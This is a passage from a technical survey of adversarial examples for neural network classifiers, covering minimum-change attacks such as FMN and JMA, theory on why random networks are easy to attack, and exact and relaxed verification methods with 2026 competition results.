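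Another difference is that BOSS stops at the first image within both tolerances, whereas the Carlini–Wagner L2 attack normally keeps searching for a smaller change after it succeeds. This could explain part of the difference in both time and distance. The paper doesn't give the tolerances or the number of images for this experiment.

Comparisons like this are common. *AttackBench* (2024) observes that each new attack appears to beat its predecessors, but is tested in a different set-up, with different settings and a different number of passes through the network. It gives every attack the same maximum number of passes and scores how close each comes to the best solution. The CIFAR-10 results show that BOSS-T can reliably produce confident targeted examples for this classifier, but without such controls they can't establish which method is better or how far any of them is from the smallest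 possible change.

### Searching for the smallest change

PGD needs a distance budget in advance, so an attacker who wants a small change can run it inside the binary search from the first section. Because a failed attack does not prove that no suitable input exists within the budget, the result is only an upper bound on the smallest distance, as *Adversarial Frontiers* (2026) notes for minimum-distance attacks in general. Running several attacks and keeping the closest result can tighten the bound and never loosens it. The same paper uses targeted runs even when any wrong label will do, because aiming at a particular label sends the search along a different path.

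The fast minimum-norm attack (FMN) adjusts the budget during a single run. It shrinks the budget by a few per cent whenever the current input is misclassified and enlarges it otherwise. It then takes a gradient step and projects the result onto the new budget. The adjustments become smaller over time, and the attack returns the closest misclassified input it has found.

Mura and colleagues improved FMN by tuning its loss, update rule and step sizes separately for each network. They tested it on 12 networks trained to resist attacks and compared it with APGD, a version of PGD that adjusts its step sizes automatically. The attacks were untargeted, and the L∞ budgets were 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and 4/255 for ImageNet. The tuned attack fooled seven of the nine CIFAR-10 networks and all three ImageNet networks on more images than APGD did.

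It also found small changes faster, taking about 5 seconds per run, while APGD took about 20 seconds because it needed a binary search with five budgets. The 5 seconds exclude tuning, which took about 263 seconds for each combination of loss, update rule and step-size schedule and has to be repeated for every new network. Mura and colleagues also switched off APGD's random restarts so that all attacks would start from the same point.

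The choice of loss consistently affected the results. The best settings for most networks used a loss that divides the difference between two logits by the gap between the largest and third-largest logits. Multiplying all the logits by ten doesn't change this ratio, so the attacker doesn't need new step sizes for a network with larger logits.

An attacker who can't inspect the target network has to prepare the input on another one, and the smallest change that fools that network may not fool the target. In our small example, (0.75, 0.25) lies on the boundary. If the target network requires a gap of 0.52 instead of 0.5, this input fails but (0.8, 0.2) still works. Wu, Cinà and colleagues (2025), in *HORNET*, therefore run a fixed-budget attack on a network they can inspect and test the result on the target. They double the budget until the target makes a mistake, then use binary search to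 reduce it. They combined this procedure with 41 existing attack implementations and report that it fooled target networks with smaller changes than earlier methods needed.

### Solving a linear version of the problem

The attacks described so far take many small steps, whereas JMA, the attack by Tondi and colleagues, is designed to reach the target in one step. It approximates the network as linear around the current input and solves the resulting problem exactly.

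Let f(x) be the list of logits, and let J be the Jacobian, a table of the slope of each logit with respect to each input coordinate. For a small change δ, the logits change by about Jδ. If the attacker wants them to change by d, the change to the input with the smallest L2 length is

δ = Jᵀ(JJᵀ)⁻¹d,

and its squared length is dᵀ(JJᵀ)⁻¹d. For a single logit difference, this is the L2 formula for linear networks from the previous section.

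An attacker who only wants a certain label can choose among many output points, and the one nearest the current output may require a larger input change than others. Suppose one input coordinate lowers the logit of the current label A at a rate of 1, another raises the logit of the target label B at a rate of 3, and B has to gain 1.2 on A. The nearest output point lowers A's logit by 0.6 and raises B's by 0.6, which requires input changes of 0.6 and 0.2, with an L2 length of 0.63. Lowering A's logit by 0.12 and raising B's by 1.08 requires changes of 0.12 and 0.36, with a length of 0.38.

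JMA finds the output point with the target label that needs the smallest estimated change to the input. It does this by minimising dᵀ(JJᵀ)⁻¹d, where J is the network's Jacobian, over all output changes d that give the target label. Tondi and colleagues turn this convex problem into a least-squares problem with non-negative unknowns, which standard solvers handle quickly. If the resulting input has the target label, a short binary search moves it back towards the input it came from. If it doesn't, the attack takes a small step in the computed direction, recalculates the Jacobian and repeats the process.

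The experiments used 200 images per task with a random target for each, and a time limit of one hour per attack. JMA's gains were largest for networks in which many outputs have to change together. Some classifiers, for instance, represent each label by a code of +1s and −1s that all the outputs must match. On a traffic-sign classifier of this kind, JMA succeeded in 98% of cases and took 9.4 seconds on average. The best competing attack reached 93% with a similar amount of change, but needed over a thousand iterations, compared with about 29 for JMA. The Carlini–Wagner attack succeeded in only about 30% of cases.

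Other networks give a separate yes-or-no label for each of 20 kinds of object that may be in a picture. When the target changed about two of these labels, JMA and an adapted Carlini–Wagner attack both always succeeded, but JMA was about 64 times faster. With ten changes, JMA succeeded in nearly 90% of cases, roughly 16 percentage points more than the Carlini–Wagner attack. When all 20 labels had to change, JMA succeeded in 26% of cases and the Carlini–Wagner attack in none. On a different dataset with 81 labels, JMA changed ten chosen labels for every image, while the other attacks never succeeded.

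For an ordinary traffic-sign classifier with one output per label, JMA's advantage was smaller. It was faster than the Carlini–Wagner attack and succeeded more often, but changed the images more. Tondi and colleagues call JMA "nearly optimal", which refers to the linear version of the problem. The real network is not linear between the reference and the solution, and there is no bound on the resulting error. The derivation also leaves out the limits on pixel values, which the program enforces afterwards by clipping.

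Even so, the linear approximation was often good enough. In several experiments, the average number of iterations was below seven, including six for the final binary search, so a single linear step must have reached the target in many of these cases.

### When the input can't take every value

All these attacks treat the input as a list of real numbers, but a stored image usually has only 256 levels per colour. In our small network, the closest solution is (0.75, 0.25), which is 191.25 and 63.75 on a scale from 0 to 255. Rounding gives 191 and 64, a gap of 127/255, or about 0.498, so the network returns label A and the attack fails. The levels 192 and 64 would have worked. An attacker can avoid this by choosing a small positive κ, which leaves room for rounding errors.

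With fewer levels, there may be no solution nearby, or none at all. In Wurm's backdoor-detection example, the patch that should force the chosen label is a single pixel that must be 0 or 1.

The network is a variant of the 3SAT networks. For a variable u with input z, it gives the literal "u" the value 2(z − ½) and the literal "not u" the value 2(½ − z), each clipped to [0, 1]. If z is 0 or 1, exactly one literal is true, but if z is ½, both have the value 0 and are therefore false.

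The formula is (u or not u or u), which is true for either value of u. The network outputs 1 if the formula is true and 0 if it is false, and it predicts the chosen label if the output is below ½. Setting the pixel to 0 or 1 gives an output of 1, so the network has no backdoor of this kind. But if the pixel can take any real value, setting it to ½ gives an output of 0 and therefore the chosen label. Every value strictly between 0.25 and 0.625 works, but rounding any of them to 0 or 1 returns the output to 1.

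Relaxing the inputs from discrete to real values doesn't hurt an attacker who wants a high output from this type of network. Wurm proves that rounding every input to 0 or 1 never lowers the output, so a discrete input can achieve an output at least as high as any real input can. Relaxation causes problems only when the attacker wants a low output. Whether it is safe therefore depends on the output constraint as well as the network.

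Allowing real values adds possible inputs and removes none, so if a complete search finds no real-valued solution, there is no discrete solution either. But finding a real-valued solution doesn't show that a discrete one exists. To check whether it yields one, it has to be rounded and run through the network again. Wurm suggests that this may be why gradient-based backdoor detectors sometimes reconstruct triggers that nobody planted, but offers no experiments.

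The difficulty is greater for text, because there is usually no meaningful value halfway between two words. An attacker can represent words as lists of real numbers and apply gradient descent to those, but the result may not correspond to any words. Replacing it with the nearest words can change the network's output considerably.

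## Why are such inputs usually easy to find in trained networks?

Each network in the hardness proofs encodes a problem such as finding a clique, and there is no obvious reason why training would produce such a network. Marro and Lombardi (2023), in *Computational Asymmetries in Robust Classification*, give another such proof, by reduction from 3SAT, and say they chose their networks without considering how likely such networks are to arise naturally.

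A full explanation must cover both why suitable inputs lie so close to ordinary ones and why a simple search finds them. Montanari and Wu (2022) point out in *Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations* that explaining the first may not explain the second. For example, if inputs are spread evenly over a high-dimensional sphere and each label covers a sizeable share of it, almost every input is close to a decision boundary. This is true of any classifier, but an attacker can't tell from it which way to move the input.

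To explain why the search succeeds, theorists have mostly studied networks with random weights, which is how networks start out before training.

### A linear classifier with many inputs

The main idea already works for a classifier without hidden units, which computes f(x) = w·x from d inputs and uses the sign of f as the label. Each input is +1 or −1, so x has length √d. Each weight is random, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1/√d, so w has length about 1.

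For d = 10,000, the output is a sum of 10,000 terms of typical size 0.01 with random signs. The terms mostly cancel, so the output is typically about 1 in size. An attacker can choose a change whose contributions to the output all have the same sign. If f = 1, moving the input a distance of 1 against the direction of w brings the output to zero, and any further step changes the label. The input has length 100, so this is a change of 1%.

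| Inputs (d) | Length of x | L2 change needed | Share of x's length | L∞ change needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 1 | 10% | 0.125 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 1 | 1% | 0.0125 |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 1 | 0.1% | 0.00125 |

(The output is 1 in every row. The last column uses the formula for linear networks from an earlier section, with an average weight size of 0.8/√d.)

A random change is much less effective. With 10,000 inputs, a step of length 1 in a random direction changes the output by only about 0.01, so a random step would have to be about as long as the input to change the label. The attacker can get the direction from the gradient, which is w for a linear classifier.

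The calculation depends on w being nearly perpendicular to x, as two random directions in a high-dimensional space almost always are. If w pointed in the same direction as x, the output would be 100, and the attacker would have to move x a distance of 100. Training could in principle bring the two directions closer together.

### One gradient step in a random network

Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues (2021), in *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks*, prove that a network with a hidden layer behaves in much the same way. Their ReLU network has d inputs and k hidden units, and computes

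f(x) = (1/√k) · Σ a_i max(0, w_i·x).

Every entry of each weight list w_i is an independent Gaussian number with variance 1/d, and each a_i is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The input x has length √d and doesn't depend on the weights. The theorem says that there are constants C₁ to C₄ for which the following holds. Choose a failure probability γ, and assume that

- k ≥ C₁ d log² d, and
- d / log d ≥ C₂ log⁴ k · log(1/γ).

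Then, with probability at least 1 − γ, adding η∇f(x) to the input changes the sign of the output. Here ∇f(x) is the gradient, and η has magnitude C₃√log(1/γ) and the opposite sign to f(x). The length of this step is at most C₄√log(1/γ).

The first condition makes the hidden layer somewhat wider than the input, and the second stops it from being exponentially wider. The limit on the step's length doesn't grow with d, while the input's length is √d, so the step shrinks relative to the input as d grows, as in the table above.

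The proof has three parts. First, the output is small. It is a sum of k terms with random signs, divided by √k, and its mean square is ½, so its typical size is about 0.7.

Second, the gradient is not small. It is the sum of a_i w_i over the units that are on, again divided by √k. About half the units are on, and each w_i has a length of about 1. Because the signs are random, the squared length of the sum is about k/2, so the gradient's length is about √(k/2)/√k, or 0.7. If the network were linear, a step of length 0.7/0.7 = 1 would typically be enough.

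Third, the network is nearly linear over that distance. The gradient changes only when hidden units switch on or off. A unit's weighted input is typically about 1 in size, and a step of length 1 in a given direction changes it by only about 1/√d. With d = 10,000 inputs and a million hidden units, such a step switches about 0.3% of the units if its direction is perpendicular to x and chosen without looking at the weights. This changes the gradient by a vector of length about 0.06, or 8% of the gradient's length, which is too little to stop the output from changing sign.

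An attacker who uses the gradient is using the network's weights, since the gradient depends on them. Bubeck and colleagues therefore show that the gradient changes little in all directions simultaneously.

The same example shows why a network can be easy to attack even when exact analysis looks hopeless. A hidden unit can switch within a distance of 1 if its weighted input is between about −1 and 1, as it is for about 68% of the units. An exact method would have to deal with about 680,000 units that could switch, but an attacker's single step in one direction switches only about 3,200, and the effects of those switches largely cancel. In the 3SAT networks, by contrast, the gradient at the reference input can be zero.

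Bubeck and colleagues add that one direction, the sum of all the a_i w_i, would work for almost any input. It comes from the linear part of the network, which we get by writing max(0, z) as z/2 + |z|/2 and adding up the z/2 terms. The slope of this part is the same everywhere.

### Deeper and wider networks

Daniely and Schacham (2020) proved the first theorem of this kind in *Most ReLU Networks Suffer from ℓ² Adversarial Perturbations*. It covers networks of any fixed depth in which each layer is much narrower than the one before. In most such networks, continuously following the gradient from x changes the sign of the output within a distance of about ‖x‖/√d, ignoring logarithmic factors, where ‖x‖ is the length of x.

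The proof doesn't need the network to be nearly linear. It shows that the gradient has length at least some constant c everywhere near x, although its direction may change. If x has length √d, the output is at most about √(log d) in size, so an attacker who keeps going downhill must bring the output to zero within a distance of about √(log d)/c. The gradient can't vanish because a random layer with far fewer outputs than inputs can still produce outputs in every direction, even if only a fifth of its inputs are on.

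*Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks* (Bartlett, Bubeck and Cherapanamjeri, 2021) replaces the requirement that layers shrink with a weaker one. For a fixed number of layers, the narrowest layer's width only has to exceed a certain power of the logarithm of the widest layer's width. A single gradient step then changes the output's sign with high probability, and the step's length relative to x is again proportional to 1/√d.

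In the proof, the exponent in that condition is 240 times the number of hidden layers, so no network of realistic size comes near to meeting it. The theorem describes what happens as networks grow without limit, so we need experiments to know about ordinary sizes. Bubeck and colleagues tested 100 random networks on 100 inputs each for every combination of sizes. With one hidden layer and more than about 50 inputs and 50 hidden units, a gradient step changed the sign every time. The same was true of networks with up to six hidden layers once they were wide enough, and the width needed seemed to increase with depth.

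However, Bartlett and colleagues also prove that a random network computes an almost constant function if its number of layers grows as a suitable power of the number of inputs. Its label then hardly ever changes, so there is no nearby input with a different label for an attacker to find.

Extreme width, however, does not make these inputs harder to find. Earlier results for wide networks did not cover exponentially wide layers, so it was unclear whether such networks were more robust. Montanari and Wu remove the upper limit on width and allow almost any continuous activation function. They only need the network to be nearly linear along the gradient, the one direction the attack uses.

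### From random to trained networks

Trained networks do not have random weights, and Bartlett and colleagues list as an open question whether training preserves the nearly linear behaviour. Several results partly answer this question.

*Origins of Low-dimensional Adversarial Perturbations* (2022) allows the output layer to be trained while the other layers stay random, and still finds adversarial changes about √d times smaller than a typical input.

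*Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces* (2023) analyzes networks whose hidden layer is trained too, but assumes that the data lie in a linear subspace with fewer dimensions than the input space. Suppose that one corner pixel is black, with the value 0, in every training image. Gradient descent changes each hidden unit's weights by a combination of training images, so the weight on that pixel keeps its random starting value. An attacker can exploit this weight by brightening the pixel. The same is true of every direction perpendicular to all the training data.

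This explanation also suggests a remedy, which is to start with smaller weights or to shrink all the weights slightly at each training step (L2 regularisation). Both reduce the network's sensitivity in these directions, so an attacker who relies on these directions must change the input more. For example, with a step size of 0.01 and a regularisation strength of 0.01, the leftover weights shrink to less than 1% of their starting values after 50,000 steps. The argument doesn't cover directions that the data do use.

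Montanari and Wu mention another result, for fully trained two-layer ReLU networks that classify all their training data correctly. Such networks are vulnerable if the number of training examples is at most about √d, where d is the number of inputs. For images of 28 by 28 pixels, d is 784, so the result applies only to training sets of up to about 28 examples.

Some direct evidence also comes from Daniely and Schacham, who trained networks with two to eight layers to tell even from odd handwritten digits in the MNIST dataset. They scaled each image to a length of 28, for which the theory of random networks predicts that a change of about 1 is enough to alter the label. Gradient descent changed the label of most of 1,000 test images by moving them at most a few units.

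The CIFAR-10 results in the previous section are roughly consistent with this. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values. If they are typically about 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, then ‖x‖/√d is about 0.5, and the Carlini–Wagner L2 attack needed a mean change of 0.42. This is suggestive, but other explanations could also predict distances of a similar size.

### When the output has to match exactly

An attacker usually needs only the right label, but an instance of BOSS can also require an exact output. Researchers have studied this stricter requirement in generative networks, which turn a short list of numbers, called the code, into an image. Inverting such a network means finding a code that produces a given image, which is an input synthesis problem with an exact output and no limit on the distance from a given input.

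Lei, Jalal and colleagues (2019), in *Inverting Deep Generative Models, One Layer at a Time*, show that inverting one ReLU layer takes only a linear program, but that inverting several layers is NP-hard. A small construction of our own shows how a second layer can encode 3SAT. Give each variable an input a, where 1 means true and −1 means false, and two hidden units, a⁺ = max(0, a) and a⁻ = max(0, −a). For the formula (a or b or c) and (not a or not b or c), the outputs are

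- a⁺ + a⁻, b⁺ + b⁻ and c⁺ + c⁻, each of which must equal 1
- max(0, a⁻ + b⁻ + c⁻ − 2), which must equal 0
- max(0, a⁺ + b⁺ + c⁻ − 2), which must equal 0.

The first three outputs are |a|, |b| and |c|, so a, b and c must each be 1 or −1 to give the wanted output (1, 1, 1, 0, 0). Each of the last two outputs is the number of false literals in a clause minus 2, or 0 if that is negative, so it is positive only if all three literals are false. Finding an input that gives the wanted output therefore means satisfying the formula. For example, (1, −1, −1) gives the wanted output, while (−1, −1, −1) gives (1, 1, 1, 1, 0).

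With random weights, the problem becomes easy if each layer is sufficiently wider than the one before. Suppose a layer turns 100 values into 300. Each of its units is on with probability ½, so about 150 have positive outputs, and each of these gives a linear equation for the 100 unknown values. The chance that fewer than 100 units are on is below one in a hundred million, so we can almost always solve the equations, recover the layer's input exactly, and do the same for the layer before it. Lei and colleagues prove that this works with high probability at any fixed depth if the weights are independent Gaussians and each layer is wider than the previous one by a constant factor greater than 2.

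In the 3SAT construction, the wanted output doesn't determine the hidden activation pattern. It requires a⁺ + a⁻ to be 1 but leaves open which of the two is positive, so there are too few equations to determine the input. In the wide random network, each layer's output shows which of its units are on, so there is no need to search through activation patterns.

Gradient descent has a similar guarantee, though under a stronger condition. Hand and Voroninski (2017), in *Global Guarantees for Enforcing Deep Generative Priors by Empirical Risk*, assume random Gaussian weights and require each layer's width to be at least a constant times n log n, where n is the previous layer's width. They show that, with high probability, the squared error between the produced image and the wanted image has a downhill direction at every nonzero code except those near the right code or near a negative multiple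 of it. An attacker can try both regions and keep the better result.

Both guarantees assume that the network can produce the target image, at least approximately. They also don't apply directly to classifiers, whose layers usually get narrower. But a classifier has few outputs to match. With ten labels, fixing every logit gives ten equations in hundreds or thousands of unknowns. Where the network is nearly linear, these equations are usually easy to solve with a small change to the input.

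### How close attacks come to the smallest change

Results on random networks can only suggest why attacks succeed on trained ones. To measure how well attacks do on trained networks, researchers compare them with a complete verifier, a program that, given enough time, either finds a suitable input or proves that none exists. Running the verifier repeatedly with different distance limits gives the exact smallest distance to a suitable input, but only for small networks.

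Carlini and colleagues made an early comparison of this kind in 2017, on MNIST. They tested the Carlini–Wagner attack on ten images with nine target labels each, using an ordinary network and one trained to resist attacks. Marro and Lombardi made a much larger comparison in 2023. They ran seven methods, including random noise, on every image and kept the closest input that any of them found. Their attacks were untargeted, so any wrong label counted as a success. The table gives the results for L∞ distance.

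| | Carlini and colleagues, MNIST | Marro and Lombardi, MNIST | Marro and Lombardi, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained networks | 2 | 9 | 9 |
| Weights per network | about 20,000 | 2,700 to 80,000 | 1,900 to 18,000 |
| Tests per network | 90 | 2,241 | 2,269 |
| Tests with an exact minimum | 38 and 81 of 90 | 88% on average | 84% on average |
| Mean gap between attack and minimum | 12% | 4.1% | 2.2% |

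In Marro and Lombardi's tests, the attacks found inputs whose distance from the original image was within 1/255 (one step in a stored pixel's value) of the minimum for 80% of the MNIST images and 98% of the CIFAR-10 images.

Combining attacks contributed a lot to this result. Projected gradient descent alone found changes that were 11% larger than the minimum on MNIST and 19% larger on CIFAR-10. Another attack, when used alone, found changes about six times too large on CIFAR-10, but removing it increased the group's mean excess over the minimum from 2.2% to 2.5%, because it sometimes succeeded where the others did badly.

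Extra computing time made little difference. The full exact comparison took about 45,000 core-hours on a computing cluster. A faster version of the attacks took about eight hours on one desktop computer and had mean gaps of 4.7% and 2.0%.

Random noise did much worse, with distances about 5 times the minimum on MNIST and 13 times on CIFAR-10. By the linear calculation, this ratio should grow with √d, so it should roughly double from MNIST's 784 inputs to CIFAR-10's 3,072. The measured ratio grew by a factor of about 2.5, although the networks also differed.

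Some failures were larger than the averages suggest. Carlini and colleagues found many cases in which the closest input was 30% or 40% closer than the one the attack found. The attack had descended in the wrong direction and stopped at a local minimum. When they first moved the image slightly towards the known closest input, the attack found that input, but random first steps didn't help much.

The measured gaps may also be too small, because both studies leave out the tests that the exact program couldn't finish. In the 2017 study, the attack's mean distance on the ordinary network was 0.042 for the finished tests and 0.063 for all 90, so the finished tests were not typical. Marro and Lombardi also spent about four months looking for networks that were reasonably accurate but simple enough for their exact program, and their ordinary CIFAR-10 networks were right only 48% to 56% of the time.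 Both studies give good evidence that attacks come close to the minimum on small networks, but larger and more accurate networks may differ.

Robust training increases the distance to the closest solution. On the 35 tests that finished for both of the 2017 networks, it raised the mean distance from 0.039 to 0.165, while the attack's mean gap stayed at about 12%. In Marro and Lombardi's tests, training against projected gradient descent increased the mean gap from about 3.1% to 5.2% on MNIST and from 1.7% to 3.6% on CIFAR-10, averaged over three network designs. Attacks therefore still came close to the minimum, but the single-step explanation fits less well after robust training. Earlier work cited by Bubeck and colleagues had shown that networks trained against one-step attacks can resist a single gradient step and still fail against an attack that takes several.

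## What can be proved when an attack finds nothing?

A failed attack doesn't prove that no suitable input exists. The 2026 competition for verification programs included 60 instances on synthetic networks, some with solutions hidden where projected gradient descent is unlikely to find them. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that a simple program relying on this attack found no solutions, while the best program found 45.

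Proving that there is no solution, or counterexample, is the co-NP side of the problem, where a short proof may not exist.

### One binary variable per unit

An exact method describes each ReLU unit with linear inequalities and one variable that must be 0 or 1. Take a unit h = max(0, z), and suppose that z always lies between l and u, where l is negative and u is positive. (If z can't change sign, the unit is linear and needs no such variable.) The inequalities are

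- h ≥ 0
- h ≥ z
- h ≤ u·a
- h ≤ z − l(1 − a)

where a is the binary variable. If a = 1, the second and fourth inequalities force h to equal z, and the first then requires z to be at least 0, so the unit is on. If a = 0, the first and third force h to be 0, and the second requires z to be at most 0, so the unit is off.

Adding linear constraints for the distance limit and the output gives a mixed-integer linear program, which general-purpose solvers can handle. The program can minimise the L∞ distance instead of limiting it. Troxell, Alexandr and colleagues (2026) use this method in *Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances* to compute the exact distance to the nearest counterexample for small networks.

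### Allowing fractions

The binary variables make the program hard to solve. Letting each a take any value from 0 to 1 gives a convex relaxation, which is an ordinary linear program that can be solved in polynomial time.

For a unit whose input ranges from −1 to 2, the last two inequalities are h ≤ 2a and h ≤ z + 1 − a. Doubling the second and adding it to the first removes a and leaves 3h ≤ 2z + 2. The relaxed unit therefore has to satisfy only

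h ≥ 0, h ≥ z and h ≤ ⅔(z + 1).

These inequalities describe a triangle with corners at (−1, 0), (0, 0) and (2, 2). In general, the third one is h ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l).

| z | −1 | −0.5 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True value of h | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Largest h in the triangle | 0 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 1.33 | 2 |

The error is largest at z = 0, where the relaxation allows an output of 0.67 from a unit whose true output is 0. The largest error is always −lu/(u − l), so it is small when the range from l to u extends only slightly past 0 on one side. For a range from −0.1 to 2, it is about 0.095.

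The triangle contains every input-output pair the real unit can produce, so if the relaxed network has no solution, the real network has none either. But a solution of the relaxed network may use values that the real network can't produce. In that case, the real network may or may not have a solution.

### Bounds for a whole network

Solving a linear program for a large network is still slow, so most verifiers use bounds that are faster to compute. The crudest method gives each unit an interval of possible values and passes these intervals from layer to layer. It loses track of which values depend on each other. Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026), in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, give an example with two inputs between −1 and 1. Their sum and their difference each lie between −2 and 2, so interval arithmetic gives a range of −4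 to 4 when it adds the sum to the difference. The true total is twice the first input, so it must lie between −2 and 2.

The errors accumulate with depth. When Vorobyov and Ilyushin used intervals for some of the intermediate bounds in networks that classify handwritten digits, the final bounds moved by up to 5.6 in a four-layer network and by up to 792 in a six-layer one.

A method called CROWN keeps the dependencies by bounding each unit between two straight lines. The upper line is the top of the triangle, and the lower line is λz, where λ is any number from 0 to 1. Substituting these lines backwards through the layers bounds the network's output by a linear function of its input, whose smallest value within an L∞ budget is easy to compute.

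We can try this on one input s between −1 and 1 and the output

y = 0.1 + max(0, s + ½) − max(0, s − ½).

Suppose y is the current label's lead over the target label, so the network is safe if y is always positive. The first unit is never smaller than the second, so y is at least 0.1 and the network is safe. The upper line for the second unit is ¼(s + 1). With λ = 0 or λ = 1 for the first unit, the lower bound on y is −0.4. The best choice, λ = ¼, raises the bound to −0.025, but proving safety requires a positive bound.

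A refinement called α-CROWN uses gradient ascent to look for good values of λ. Every λ from 0 to 1 gives a valid bound, so an unsuccessful search only leaves the bound looser than it could be, whereas an unsuccessful search in an attack can miss a solution.

### Branch and bound

A verifier that stops at this point is fast but incomplete, since its answer may be "unknown". A complete verifier divides the problem further:

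1. Compute a lower bound on y for the current region. If it is positive, the region contains no counterexample.
2. Otherwise, test some inputs from the region, such as the one where the relaxation reached its lowest value. If the real network gives y ≤ 0 on any of them, that input is a counterexample and the search ends.
3. Otherwise, choose a unit that could still be on or off, and split the region into the part where it is on and the part where it is off.
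4. Return to step 1 for each part.

In the example, the relaxation reaches −0.025 at s = −½, but the real output there is 0.1, so this point isn't a counterexample. Splitting the first unit into two cases proves that the example is safe. When the unit is off, s is at most −½, the second unit is off too, and y is exactly 0.1. When it is on, s is at least −½, which narrows the second unit's range. The second unit's upper line becomes ⅓(s + ½), so y is at least 0.1 + ⅔(s + ½), which is never below 0.1.

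The procedure always ends, because the relaxation is exact once every unit is fixed. But with n units there can be up to 2^n parts. If a splitting rule were fast to apply and always needed only polynomially many parts, the procedure would solve an NP-complete problem in polynomial time.

The number of parts can grow quickly in a larger version of the example. Suppose there are 100 copies of the pair of units, each with its own input, and y is 0.1 plus the average of the 100 differences. The first bound is again −0.025. Splitting the first unit of a pair removes only that pair's error, so the bound stays at or below zero until 21 pairs have been split. Every part therefore needs 21 splits, which gives 2^21 parts, or about two million.

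Splitting the second unit of each pair instead takes only 110 parts. When that unit is on, its pair's difference is exactly 1, which offsets the errors of eight other pairs and often settles the part early. The choice of which unit to split can therefore affect the running time far more than the speed of the computer does.

Practical verifiers are often fast because most units can't switch within a small budget, and because the bounds eliminate many parts long before every unit is fixed. Most verifiers also run a gradient attack first to find easy counterexamples. For networks with few inputs, they may split the range of an input instead of splitting on a unit. On a graphics processor, the software behind the verifier α,β-CROWN can bound up to hundreds of thousands of parts at once.

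Memory then becomes a limit. Vorobyov and Ilyushin calculated that a single layer with 4,096 inputs and 262,144 units needs about 4 gigabytes for its weights alone. They spread the weights over two processors without changing any of the bounds, but found that the adjustable slopes λ took more memory than the weights during branch and bound.

### Relaxing several units together

The triangle is the smallest convex region that contains all the values a single unit can actually take, so replacing it with another convex region for each unit separately can't improve the bounds. Solving the linear program exactly, instead of using CROWN's approximation, could still improve them.

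Salman, Yang and colleagues tested this in *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* (2019). They used more than 22 years of processor time to solve the linear program with all the triangles for networks trained on MNIST and CIFAR-10. This hardly narrowed the gap between what attacks could find and what fast verifiers could prove. They concluded that there is a limit to what methods that relax one unit at a time can prove.

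Inequalities that link several units can overcome this limit. In our example, the first unit's value in each pair is never below the second's. Adding this inequality for all 100 pairs proves that y is at least 0.1, without splitting.

Verifiers have to find such inequalities automatically, and one way is to learn them from branch and bound. Suppose the search shows that no counterexample has unit 3 on and unit 7 off. Then every counterexample satisfies a₃ + (1 − a₇) ≤ 1, where a₃ and a₇ are the units' binary variables. This inequality also excludes some fractional values that the relaxation would otherwise allow, which tightens the bounds elsewhere in the search. α,β-CROWN includes a method of this type, called BICCOS.

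Joint relaxations can also allow values that the network never produces. Suppose two units compute max(0, a) and max(0, −a), where a lies between −1 and 1. At least one of them is always 0, so the smaller of the two values is always 0. But any convex region that contains (1, 0) and (0, 1) also contains (½, ½). So if the next layer computes the smaller value, even the tightest convex relaxation of the first layer allows it to be ½.

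Treating both layers together would solve this case. However, *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification* (Mao, Zhang and Vechev, 2025) proves that for any fixed number of units and layers treated together, the relaxation is still inexact for some networks. It also shows that first adding a polynomial number of suitable ReLU units to the network can make such relaxations exact, which doesn't work for relaxations of single units. Joint relaxations can thus greatly reduce splitting, but they don't remove the need for it in general.

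### What verifiers could prove in 2026

The annual verification competition gives the broadest measure of current performance. In 2026, its main track had 3,373 instances, on networks ranging from about a hundred weights to 138 million. Each instance had its own time limit, and the average was 141 seconds. The winner, α,β-CROWN, proved 1,982 instances safe (59%) and found counterexamples in 1,182 (35%). The remaining 209 (6%) included one answer that the organisers judged incorrect.

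| Networks | Weights | Time limit per instance | Proved safe | Counterexample found | Not solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | 116 s | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | 20 s | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| Encoded 3SAT formulas | up to 35,000 | about 100 s | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 100 s | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 100 s | 123 | 0 | 77 |
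| VGG16 image classifier | 138 million | 20 min on average | 18 | 0 | 0 |

(All results are for α,β-CROWN.)

The collision-avoidance networks are the ones Katz and colleagues studied in 2017. Their original checks took from seconds to days, and some never finished. Three programs now solve all 186 instances.

The number of weights is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. The vision transformers are about two thousand times smaller than VGG16, but they caused more than a third of α,β-CROWN's failures. Transformers contain operations, such as softmax, that are harder to bound than ReLU units. But some of the VGG16 instances let only a single pixel change.

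The 100 formula networks are similar to those in the hardness proofs, with 2 to 100 variables. Four programs solved them all. This doesn't contradict NP-hardness, which concerns how the running time grows. Finding an input was clearly easier here than proving that none exists. Two programs found inputs for all 50 satisfiable formulas but proved none of the other 50 unsatisfiable, although both kinds of answer count equally in the score.

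Results from SuperSimple, the simple program from the start of this section, support the same conclusion. It runs projected gradient descent and then computes bounds without splitting. It found 1,007 counterexamples, 85% as many as α,β-CROWN, but only 544 proofs, 27% as many. SuperSimple ran without a graphics processor, which accounts for part of the difference.

These percentages don't estimate how often verification would succeed on ordinary problems. Nearly a third of the instances concern the sentence classifiers, which have only 128 hidden units. Without those instances, the unsolved share rises from 6% to 9%. The people who proposed the CIFAR-100 instances left out images for which basic CROWN was enough. For the transformers, they also left out images on which an attack succeeded.

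### Testing the verifiers themselves

Nobody knows the right answer to most competition instances. The organisers can detect a false claim of safety only if another program produces a counterexample. One entrant, ACT, reported all 200 transformer instances as safe, far more than any other program. These answers may be correct, but ACT was penalised on ten other instances for wrong answers or missing counterexamples.

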